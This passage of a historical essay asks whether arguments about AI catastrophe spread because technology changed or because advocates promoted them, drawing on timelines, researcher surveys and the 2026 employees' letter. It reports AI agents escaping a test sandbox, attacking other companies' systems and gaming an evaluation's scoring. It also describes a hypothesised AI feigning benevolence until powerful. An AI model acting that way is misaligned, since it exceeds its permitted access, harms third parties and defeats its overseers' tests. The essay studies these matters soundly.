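Anthropologists face the same difficulty, called Galton's problem, when they count societies. Ten neighbouring peoples with the same custom may have borrowed it from each other, so they aren't ten separate pieces of evidence about what causes the custom. In a 1975 paper, Simonton described a way to calculate the effective number of cases after allowing for such borrowing.

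*Illustration: six authors with shared sources.* A simple version assumes that every pair of cases has the same correlation *r*, which is 0 if the authors are wholly separate and 1 if they all repeat a single source. Then *n* cases carry the weight of

> *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Take Michie, Fredkin, Minsky, de Garis, Hibbard and Omohundro. If *r* is 0.5, the six carry the weight of 6 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.7. If *r* is 0.1, they carry the weight of four. More names hardly help when the correlation is high, because at 0.5 even a hundred authors would count for slightly less than two.

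Nobody has measured *r* for these authors, and it would differ between pairs. Fredkin answered McCarthy directly, for example, while Hibbard has no known link to Michie. The calculation shows only that moderate borrowing can remove most of a list's apparent weight as evidence.

Another question is what *r* should include. Two authors may agree because one read the other, or because both saw computers get cheaper. Borrowing is a reason to discount their agreement, but cheaper computers are not, because they are the cause of the agreement under the explanation from changed conditions. A historian who discounted every similarity in the authors' circumstances would therefore discount the effect being tested.

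The authors' own accounts of how they reached an idea are only a partial guide, since scientists care about being first and often say that they don't. Merton collected examples, including a biography of the surgeon W. S. Halsted that calls him indifferent to priority. Some twenty pages later, the biography prints a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work by five or six years.

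### The people missing from the timeline

Muehlhauser published his timeline on the forum Less Wrong on 31 March 2012. It has thirteen entries, from Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993, and four draw wholly or partly on fiction. When a reader asked what use the timeline was, Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship". He also hoped it would help people predict how often others independently reach conclusions about AI risk.

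The timeline is poorly suited to that second purpose. Muehlhauser included significant new ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe, so a person who independently reached an old idea is at most mentioned under someone else's entry. Michie, Fredkin and de Garis are absent. Muehlhauser also left out everyone who considered the question and saw no danger.

A commenter called Dmytry objected to this second omission on the same day. He wrote that Muehlhauser was creating a "cherry picked set" by forgetting the smart people who doubted the danger, and that these were the vast majority of those even remotely qualified. Muehlhauser, whose timeline stops at 1993, asked who had criticized the idea before then. Dmytry answered that until an unlikely idea becomes popular, people don't argue against it and simply voice other opinions. Muehlhauser invited him to send any pre-1993 criticism he found.

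Muehlhauser's reply is reasonable for a history of ideas, which can include only what somebody wrote down. But the timeline can't show how often people who consider the question reach the conclusion, because we don't know how many considered it. Twenty authors who saw a danger would be half of 40 people who thought about it, but only 1% of 2,000. Dmytry had no figures either, so his "vast majority" is also a guess.

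Some early doubters did leave a record, including Samuel, who replied to Wiener, and McCarthy. The best evidence is Michie's 1972 poll, because he asked both people who were worried and people who were not. Half of them called the risk of a takeover negligible. This supports Dmytry's complaint, since a timeline compiled from the same group by Muehlhauser's method would omit that half. But the other half did not call the risk negligible, which counts against Dmytry's guess.

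### How little a count of formulations settles

Even a complete list of separate authors would do little to show whether changed conditions or policy entrepreneurs mattered most. Several people should have found the argument if conditions made it easy to find, but several may also have found it if entrepreneurs mattered most, in which case the founders' contribution was to get others to listen.

*Illustration: updating on several formulations.* Suppose that several separate formulations would appear with probability 0.9 if changed conditions did most of the work, and with probability 0.7 if entrepreneurs did. Somebody who starts with even odds and then learns that there were several should put the probability of changed conditions at

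> 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

Finding the formulations raises the estimate from 50% to 56%. The two starting figures are guesses, but the change will be small for any two figures that are close together. Reaching 90% would take about nine unrelated pieces of evidence of this strength. Listing more authors doesn't provide them, because each new author adds the same kind of evidence on the same question.

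Repeated discovery can even be a sign that earlier statements had no effect. Merton noted that a published finding may go unnoticed until somebody makes it again. Clancy adds that people able to rediscover something usually hear about it first and then work on something else. If Wiener's warning had become part of every computer scientist's education, later authors would have cited and extended it, and there would be fewer independent formulations to count. A long run of them is thus partly a record of failed uptake, which the explanation from entrepreneurs leads us to expect. (Merton's own subject had a similar history. He found that scholars had rediscovered the theory of multiple discovery again and again without developing it.)

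Repetition also does not show that the argument is correct. Merton thought that independent discoveries help to confirm a result, but he allowed that people sometimes make the same error independently. Chemists who separately find an element can check each other's samples, but nobody in 1989 could check a claim about superintelligent machines that way. Writers who grew up on the same stories about robots might also make the same mistake.

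### Evidence that would separate the explanations

More useful evidence is the kind that one explanation leads us to expect and the other does not. Suppose that some finding would appear with probability 0.6 under changed conditions and 0.1 under entrepreneurs. That finding alone would move even odds to about 86%. Three kinds of evidence could be this informative:

| Evidence | If changed conditions did most of the work | If entrepreneurs did most of the work |
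|---|---|---|
| Timing | New authors appear soon after technical advances, in several unconnected places | New authors appear after the organizations' books, grants and conferences, even when technology has changed little |
| Uptake without the organizations | Researchers and funders act on the argument where neither organization had readers or money | Those who act on it can usually trace their interest back to one of the organizations |
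| Failed uptake before the organizations | Capable advocates fail while machines are weak, and later ones succeed with no more effort | Advocates go on failing as machines improve, until somebody pays people to work on the problem full-time |

Timing is most informative when the dates are close together. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent lamps in 1879, and an article in The Psychologist treats the shared date as especially strong evidence for social causes. Two authors who write 30 years apart have much less in common. Hibbard and Yudkowsky published four months apart, but a single pair could be a coincidence. It would be better evidence if several unconnected authors published soon after a particular advance.

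Cases where people took up the arguments without the organizations' influence are the most direct evidence of whether the founders were necessary. They are also the hardest to establish because, as with independent discovery, influence can go unrecorded. A funder may have read *Superintelligence* and never mentioned it.

A single case isn't enough to determine why an argument failed to gain acceptance. Michie had only weak machines to point to in the 1970s and never found enough money, so either could explain his failure. Separating the two explanations requires comparing advocates who worked at the same time with different backing, or at different times with similar backing.

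## Whether the arguments followed changes in technology and ideas

Most warnings about AI reflect the technology of their time. Wiener argued from a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer, and the group at Villa Serbelloni worried about computer networks that run cities. De Garis, who used evolutionary methods to build neural networks, feared machines that evolve. Weld and Etzioni wrote about software agents that delete files, and Omohundro about programs that rewrite themselves. It seems that new machines kept prompting people to work out what could go wrong. If these writers had only passed along an old argument, their versions should look more alike.

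Recognition of the arguments has also followed changes in technology. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern neural networks, began to warn of catastrophe in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about pacing AI development, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

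This is good evidence that the arguments followed changes in conditions, but a historian can find some technical advance shortly before almost any warning. A fairer test is to name the conditions first and then ask what each should have caused, and when.

| Condition | Dates | What should have followed | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing and the revival of neural networks | 1980s | Warnings in the 1980s, especially from people who built networks | De Garis (1989) | Fredkin, who argued from falling prices in 1979, before the revival; Hinton, who spoke out only in 2023 |
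| AI defined as building rational agents | Standard by 1995 | General arguments for claim 3 from the late 1990s | Yudkowsky (2002), Omohundro (2007–08) | Hibbard (2001), who thought derived interests were safe |
| Mailing lists and the web | From 1991 | More authors, in closer contact | The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky (2002–06) | De Garis's articles and Hibbard's column, which appeared in print |
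| Deep learning, then language models | From 2012 and 2022 | Recognition among researchers and the public | Hinton and Bengio (2023), the employees' letter (2026) | Researchers' median estimate of the risk, which was the same in 2016 and 2023 |

Wiener and Good wrote before any of these dates.

### Cheaper computing and neural networks

Falling hardware prices make claim 1 easier to believe, because hardware as powerful as a brain seems only a matter of time. They also make control look harder, because more people can afford to build AI. Fredkin made both points in 1979, and de Garis made them later.

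In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks have serious limits. Research funding soon dwindled to almost nothing, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser summarizes. The field revived in the mid-1980s, when Hinton and others popularized backpropagation, which trains a network of several layers by tracing each error back through its connections. De Garis published his first articles on artilects about three years later and cited the revival as a reason for confidence.

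Hinton knew these networks at least as well as de Garis did, but more than three decades passed before he campaigned publicly about the danger. The revival may have helped de Garis arrive at his argument, but it clearly did not lead everyone who took part to do the same.

The other AI boom of the 1980s also doesn't fit this explanation well. By 1986 a program called R1 was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring orders, and nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group. Yet few warnings from those years survive, apart from Minsky's afterword. Muehlhauser found that the excitement was about useful programs for narrow jobs and not about human-level AI, which may explain why there were so few. Commercial success doesn't seem to prompt the argument unless people also think the machines are becoming more general.

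### Rational agents

A rational agent chooses the action it expects to do best by its own measure of success. Russell and Norvig organized their 1995 textbook around this idea, which gave students a common way to describe any AI system, whatever its internal design. Omohundro relied on little more than the idea of a rational agent when he asked how a machine would treat its off switch.

The dates fit well. The general arguments by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro date from 2002 to 2007, after the textbook had made this definition standard.

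However, the mathematics was much older than the textbook. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem in the 1940s, and in 1952 Good wrote a paper recommending that people maximize expected utility. By 1970 he had the theory, the idea of a superintelligent machine and the worry about controlling it, but he still told a story about one cunning machine. The difference by the 1990s was that AI researchers routinely applied the theory to the systems they were building.

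The other difficulty is that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro knew one another. If the textbook's definition had been enough, some of its many readers in departments with no link to the founding organizations should have published the same derivation between 1995 and 2007. No known case fits this description, and Hibbard, who comes closest, dismissed the danger.

### Mailing lists and the web

The internet made it cheap to publish an unusual idea and easy to find the few other people who cared about it, which connected authors who would otherwise have worked alone. Muehlhauser examined a collection of published AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a "tight-knit group of futurists" that emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011–12.

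More authors can then amount to less evidence. Under the formula for authors who share sources, six authors with a correlation of 0.1 count as four independent ones. Suppose a mailing list doubles their number to twelve and raises the correlation to 0.5. They now count as

> 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8.

The correlations are invented, but the direction of the result holds generally. A surge of warnings after 1991 would be evidence that changed conditions prompted them only if the writers had not been reading each other, and those on the extropians list had been.

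The web better explains how the argument improved. Yudkowsky and Hibbard lived in different places and worked in different fields, and over four years they forced each other to state what a machine rewarded for happiness would do. Wiener's critics also replied to him, but no exchange lasted as long.

### Two authors who came too early

Wiener and Good worked when some programs could already learn and many of their colleagues expected rapid success, but before cheap computers, the neural-network revival, a standard definition of a rational agent or mailing lists. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when Wiener gave his lecture, Good wrote most of his warnings and Michie held his meeting.

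Good's warnings grew stronger as his forecasts moved later, which counts against the idea that people formulate the argument when they think the machines are near. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. Wiener and Hibbard did not expect such machines soon either.

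How close machine intelligence appears to be seems to matter more for what people do after the arguments are made. The Serbelloni group decided not to act because machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Michie then tried to organize his second conference between 1974 and 1976, just as his field was losing confidence. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was in a state of "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974, but that the problems looked harder when he joined a few years later. With confidence falling, even a better-funded campaign might have failed.

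### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network, and much of the field adopted their methods. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer thought so.

Language models had changed Hinton's mind for two reasons. They had far fewer connections than a human brain but seemed to know much more than any one person, so he suspected that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's. Copies of the same model can also share what each has learned by exchanging connection strengths, whereas people have to explain things to each other slowly.

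Hinton had encountered Bostrom's advocacy of the argument at least eight years before he changed course in 2023. A 2015 magazine profile of Bostrom records a conversation in which Hinton told him that he expected such machines no sooner than 2070 and feared that political systems would use them to terrorize people. Asked why he continued his research, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The new element in 2023 was his estimate of how much time was left.

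Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, described a similar change. In a TED talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said he had expected AI to take decades or even centuries but now thought it could be only a few years away. He was most worried about systems that act instead of just answering. In 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He too had come across the subject earlier, at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California.

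In these explanations, Hinton and Bengio both attribute their alarm to what the machines could do, and neither credits an advocate. This is good evidence of what moved them in 2023, but weaker evidence that advocacy was unnecessary. Without earlier exposure to arguments about AI risk, Hinton might have seen the same models only as a scientific success. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same models and did not become alarmed, so progress alone does not convince every expert.

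### Surveys of AI researchers

Two famous converts may not be typical of their profession. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of comparable surveys, with four surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the autumn 2023 survey. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without major disruption. They also asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

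| Answers collected | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of such machines | Median probability of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | at least 5% |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 figure in the last column comes from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016. The latest figures, which appeared only in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian news site.

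The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that second period, so the jump fits the explanation from changed conditions. Two widely publicized letters about AI safety also came out then, but they contained no new evidence about how fast the technology was advancing.

The expected dates for 32 particular tasks that Grace and colleagues included in both surveys, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers expected most of these tasks within about ten years anyway, which left less room for change. Even so, part of the thirteen-year shift may have been a change of mood about AI in general. The 2023 respondents gave 2116 for the automation of all occupations, nearly 70 years later than their date for all tasks, although the two questions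 mean almost the same thing.

Estimates of the danger changed little over time. The median was 5% in 2016, before modern language models, and still 5% in 2023. The rise to 10% in 2024 is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if a few dozen of them had answered slightly lower. On the general question, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

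Committed readers of Bostrom or Yudkowsky were not responsible for these numbers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace compares respondents by how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This supports the view that many people in the field find the danger plausible when asked about it.

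Asking researchers about existential risk draws their attention to it, as in Herbert Simon's lunch experiment. When a separate study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. The questioners also had links to the advocates. AI Impacts acknowledges that its affiliations connect it with the AI safety community, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier expert survey run from the Future of Humanity Institute itself. The median respondent in that survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050.

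Another concern is the low response rate, which was about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so unconcerned researchers did not leave in large numbers when extinction came up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less.

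An event at Harvard illustrates how large selection effects can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience answered an adapted version of the extinction question before the discussion began. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure.

In Michie's 1972 poll, about half of those who answered considered the risk of a takeover more than negligible. In December 2024, about half of those surveyed put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. The 2024 respondents were more worried, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. At least a large minority of AI researchers seem to have accepted in both periods that there was a danger, and what they were willing to do about it changed more. In 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Respondents disagreed about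 speed, with 34% most optimistic if AI progressed faster than at present, 29% if it continued at the current pace and 34% if it slowed.

### The incidents and the letter of 2026

The events of July 2026 allow a closer test, because the dates are only days apart. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a sealed test system and got onto the internet. They had then attacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly others to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to a summary of their findings in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find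 out how the test was scored and to game it.

This was new evidence for claim 2, since the agents pursued a score in ways their makers had not intended. It also supports part of claim 3, because they sought access to other systems as a means to that score. It is weaker evidence about machines in general, since the evaluation measured skill at breaking into systems. People also did not lose control permanently.

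The employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building the most advanced models, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of pacing automated AI development, but they did not demand an immediate slowdown.

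The disclosure and the letter were a week apart, but the letter opens with the automation of AI research rather than the break-in. In the opening, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories state that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Good had described this feedback loop in 1965, and employers of the signatories now considered it a practical prospect. Individual signatories quoted in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* also gave the speed of progress as their reason. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI pointed out that within four years AI had gone from understanding language to superhuman software engineering and new mathematics.

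The break-in had a more visible effect on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. A letter with more than a thousand names from rival firms may well have been in preparation before 21 July. Staff also had experience with open letters, since nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had already signed one about military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Most likely, rapid progress motivated the letter, and the break-in made staff more willing to sign it and drew more attention to it.

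Advocacy without such evidence had been less successful. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book in 2025 arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yet for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Bloomberg analysis relayed by the Greek site Insider.gr. By August, the evidence had improved much more than the arguments had, which suggests that changed conditions explain the timing.

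The advocates' argument still affected how people understood the evidence. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the break-in as partly what AI "doomers" had long worried about. Without their argument, reporters might have treated the break-in as an unusual computer crime.

In September several insiders warned more strongly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research there, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Alex Turner, who had proved the theorem about power-seeking, agreed with Coxon. Hubinger's and Turner's statements are poor evidence of a change, because both had studied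 the danger for years and Hubinger had worked at MIRI. Coxon's statement is better evidence because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, rather than on safety.

Public concern was already high before the incidents, when far fewer people were acting on it. In October 2025, nine months before the break-in, a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports. In mid-September 2026, Public First asked 2,064 American adults a different question for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% answered that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Because the questions were worded differently, comparing the polls doesn't show how much the incidents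 added to public concern.

Researchers' views may not have changed much either. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly four in ten wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That is close to the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, though the Cybernews sample is small and its question was different. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, which found them sharply divided. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60% to 80%, while others called the evidence very weak or refused to give a number.

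## What the founding organizations added

The best case for the founders comes from comparing how AI risk arguments fared before and after somebody paid people to promote them. I. J. Good's appeal of 1970 is an example from before. Omohundro's paper came out in 2008, after this funding had begun, and the Singularity Institute and Bostrom both used it within a few years.

### Good's association

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and predicted their uses. He also suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He said he raised the matter mainly in the hope that people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and safeguards by 1980 (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

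Nobody seems to have started such an association in the 1970s. Michie's 1972 meeting came closest, but its participants decided it was too early to act. In his 1974 article *The Ignorance Explosion*, Julius Lukasiewicz did repeat Good's claim that human survival may depend on building the machine early, but he added that the machine might take over instead.

Good had the standing to start an association himself. According to Barrat, Virginia Tech paid him more than its president. But he seems to have left starting one to others, and he published his appeal in the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, which few AI researchers were likely to read. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing for the Singularity Institute, cited the essay 42 years later.

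The Singularity Institute set out to build AI, so it was not at first the association Good wanted. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the institute's change of mission to 2007, two years after Bostrom's group opened at Oxford.

*Illustration: how long the wait might have lasted.* Suppose that in any year there is a fixed chance *p* that somebody founds a lasting organization on the subject. The chance that 30 years pass without one is

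> (1 − *p*)³⁰.

This is about 4% if *p* is 10%, 21% if *p* is 5%, and 40% if *p* is 3%. The gap between 1970 and 2000 therefore suggests that *p* was well below 10%. At 5%, the average delay without Yudkowsky would have been another 20 years. This estimate assumes that *p* stays fixed, but *p* probably rose steeply once deep learning took off in 2012, which would make the delay much shorter.

### How Omohundro's paper travelled

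Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Institute's summit in 2007. In a 2010 paper for the institute, Yudkowsky and colleagues relied on him for two central claims, that many AIs will tend to maximize some goal and that these AIs may have other uses for the resources people need to live. They left out his list of exceptions. They added that an unsafe machine might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it.

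Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote that the Singularity Institute was too small to do all the necessary research itself. They described its summits and visiting fellowships as ways to bring in outside talent.

Bostrom's position at Oxford gave the institute a way to publish its ideas academically. In 2008 he and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* for Oxford University Press, which included a 38-page chapter on AI by Yudkowsky. The chapter appears to be the Yudkowsky essay that Russell and Norvig discussed in their textbook about a year later.

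Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures*. He named Omohundro's paper as an example of the conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books to which the subject had mostly been confined. Nine works that used the paper show how it moved:

| Year | Work | Link to the founding organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Waser's reply | None known |
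| 2009 | Russell and Norvig's third edition | Norvig had shared a panel with Omohundro |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky and colleagues' paper, Shulman's report | Both came from the Singularity Institute |
| 2012 | Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* | Bostrom ran the Oxford institute |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | The same |
| 2015 | Brundage's review | He was reviewing Bostrom's book |
| 2016 | Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model | They wrote it for the renamed Singularity Institute |
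| 2018 | A blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems | None known |

Five of the nine uses came from the founding organizations, including every use between 2010 and 2014. By 2018, the blogger at Responsible Intelligent Systems, who thought the fear of AI drives was misguided, had found the paper through a Vox article on the dangers of AI and knew that Bostrom's book mentioned it.

Nine works are too few to show when uptake rose. Counting all citations by year and by the authors' employers would help. If outsiders began citing the paper in 2012 or 2013, the cause is more likely to be deep learning, and if they began in 2015, it is more likely to be the book.

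The textbook is the main reason to doubt that the organizations were necessary to spread Omohundro's argument. According to Time, the textbook's website lists 1,547 colleges and universities in 134 countries that use it. Students at any of them could find the argument in the third edition without hearing of Yudkowsky's institute, although that edition also discussed Yudkowsky. The organizations clearly helped, but Omohundro's argument might have reached the profession through Norvig alone.

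### The AAAI panel

While the institute was promoting the argument, the AI profession conducted its own inquiry into the danger. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, none of them Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro.

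AAAI's charge to the panel gave anxieties about AI among scientists and the public as a reason for the study. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that some panelists thought people outside the field had come to see the matter as urgent. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, gave as examples the book and forthcoming film *The Singularity Is Near*. Ray Kurzweil wrote the book and helped start the Singularity Institute's Singularity Summits, so the institute may have contributed to the excitement that the panel was responding to, but Horvitz and Selman did not name it.

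One of the panel's three groups considered the pace of progress and the loss of control. It reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and was sceptical about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists were comfortable.

The group still wanted research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely the different versions were. The other two groups dealt with nearer-term problems, such as malware that reasons about its victims and legal liability for decisions machines make.

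Nineteen of the participants met at Asilomar in February 2009. The organizers chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman stressed, however, that the biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on their research, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, that warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel thought them too alarmist.

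Yet AI researchers had published such warnings themselves, and some of the panelists had reason to know it. Oren Etzioni had co-written the 1994 paper on Asimov's First Law, and Milind Tambe had co-written the only direct response to it. David Waltz was one of the specialists de Garis cited in 1990. The panel discussed formal work in the spirit of Asimov's laws, so it remembered the research on machines that obey carelessly better than the warnings about machines that escape control.

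This time the discussion led to a long-term programme. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explained that he wanted the work to continue beyond a single meeting. He approached Stanford University in early 2014, and the university accepted that June, shortly before Bostrom's book came out. A standing committee would commission a report on AI and society every five years for a century.

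Loss of control was one of eighteen suggested topics. Horvitz asked whether it was possible, how it might happen and what research would reduce the risk. His questions were more open than the panel's advice to reassure the public, though he still expected delays in using beneficial AI to do more harm than the problems people worried about. He also thought anxieties needed attention even if they were unwarranted.

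The founding organizations had no visible part in either project, but Horvitz was a policy entrepreneur by the same definition that fits Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He succeeded where Michie had failed, with a broader programme, a richer field and a host university. His success is evidence that these particular founders were not needed, though someone like them may have been.

### *Superintelligence* and Puerto Rico

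Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made Good's feedback loop more precise. Bostrom wrote the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as

> rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Developers supply the effort at first, but the system supplies most of it after a "crossover point". If the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, its intelligence grows at a roughly steady rate.

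Critics can use the formula to identify the part they doubt. Brundage reports that Katja Grace, using funding as a proxy for effort, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between funding for a technology and its rate of progress. Eight years before his own public warnings, Bengio suggested that growing complexity might create "a kind of wall", and pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to advance faster than the rest of the world.

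Brundage thought the book showed that people could no longer ignore the risk, though he found few concrete policy proposals in it. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Musk then gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million went to a centre led by Bostrom. Adjusted for inflation, Musk's full gift was roughly a hundred times the £4,000 that Michie had sought in the 1970s.

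In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new group, brought AI researchers and advocates together in Puerto Rico for the sort of conference de Garis had asked for in 1989. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, had been an early funder of work on AI risk. That month Stuart Russell drafted an open letter and signed it first. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which was easier to endorse than a prediction of extinction. Thousands of people signed after him, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015).

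Selman's slides help explain why "a good fraction" of researchers had become more receptive in the five years after the panel. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which had finally started to work. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptual input, and now they could connect these methods to systems that saw and heard. He also mentioned deep learning, larger datasets and commercial investment on a new scale.

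This is strong evidence for changed conditions, because Selman observed the same profession before and after. The panel had access to Omohundro's paper in 2009 but remained sceptical. Over the next five years, the technology changed far more than the argument did. Selman didn't list Bostrom's book among his reasons, though he mentioned "a series of events" without naming them all.

The advocates had still influenced what researchers thought they should do. Selman saw no consensus on that question and thought technologies such as face recognition would be hard to restrict. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, and put this idea under the heading "Friendly AI by design", with Russell's name beside it. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term. The mood would probably have changed without the organizations, but they helped turn that change into a letter, a research programme and funding.

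### Stuart Russell's route

Before the founding organizations existed, Russell was already interested in what would happen if AI succeeded, as the end of his 1995 textbook shows. Chace wrote in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks* that Russell had been thinking about it for over 20 years. But Russell did not campaign for most of that time.

His campaigning began around 2013, when, according to Time magazine, he became preoccupied with his old question. An email from Human Rights Watch in 2013 led him to advocate a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, so an organization did prompt part of his activism, but it was neither of the founding organizations.

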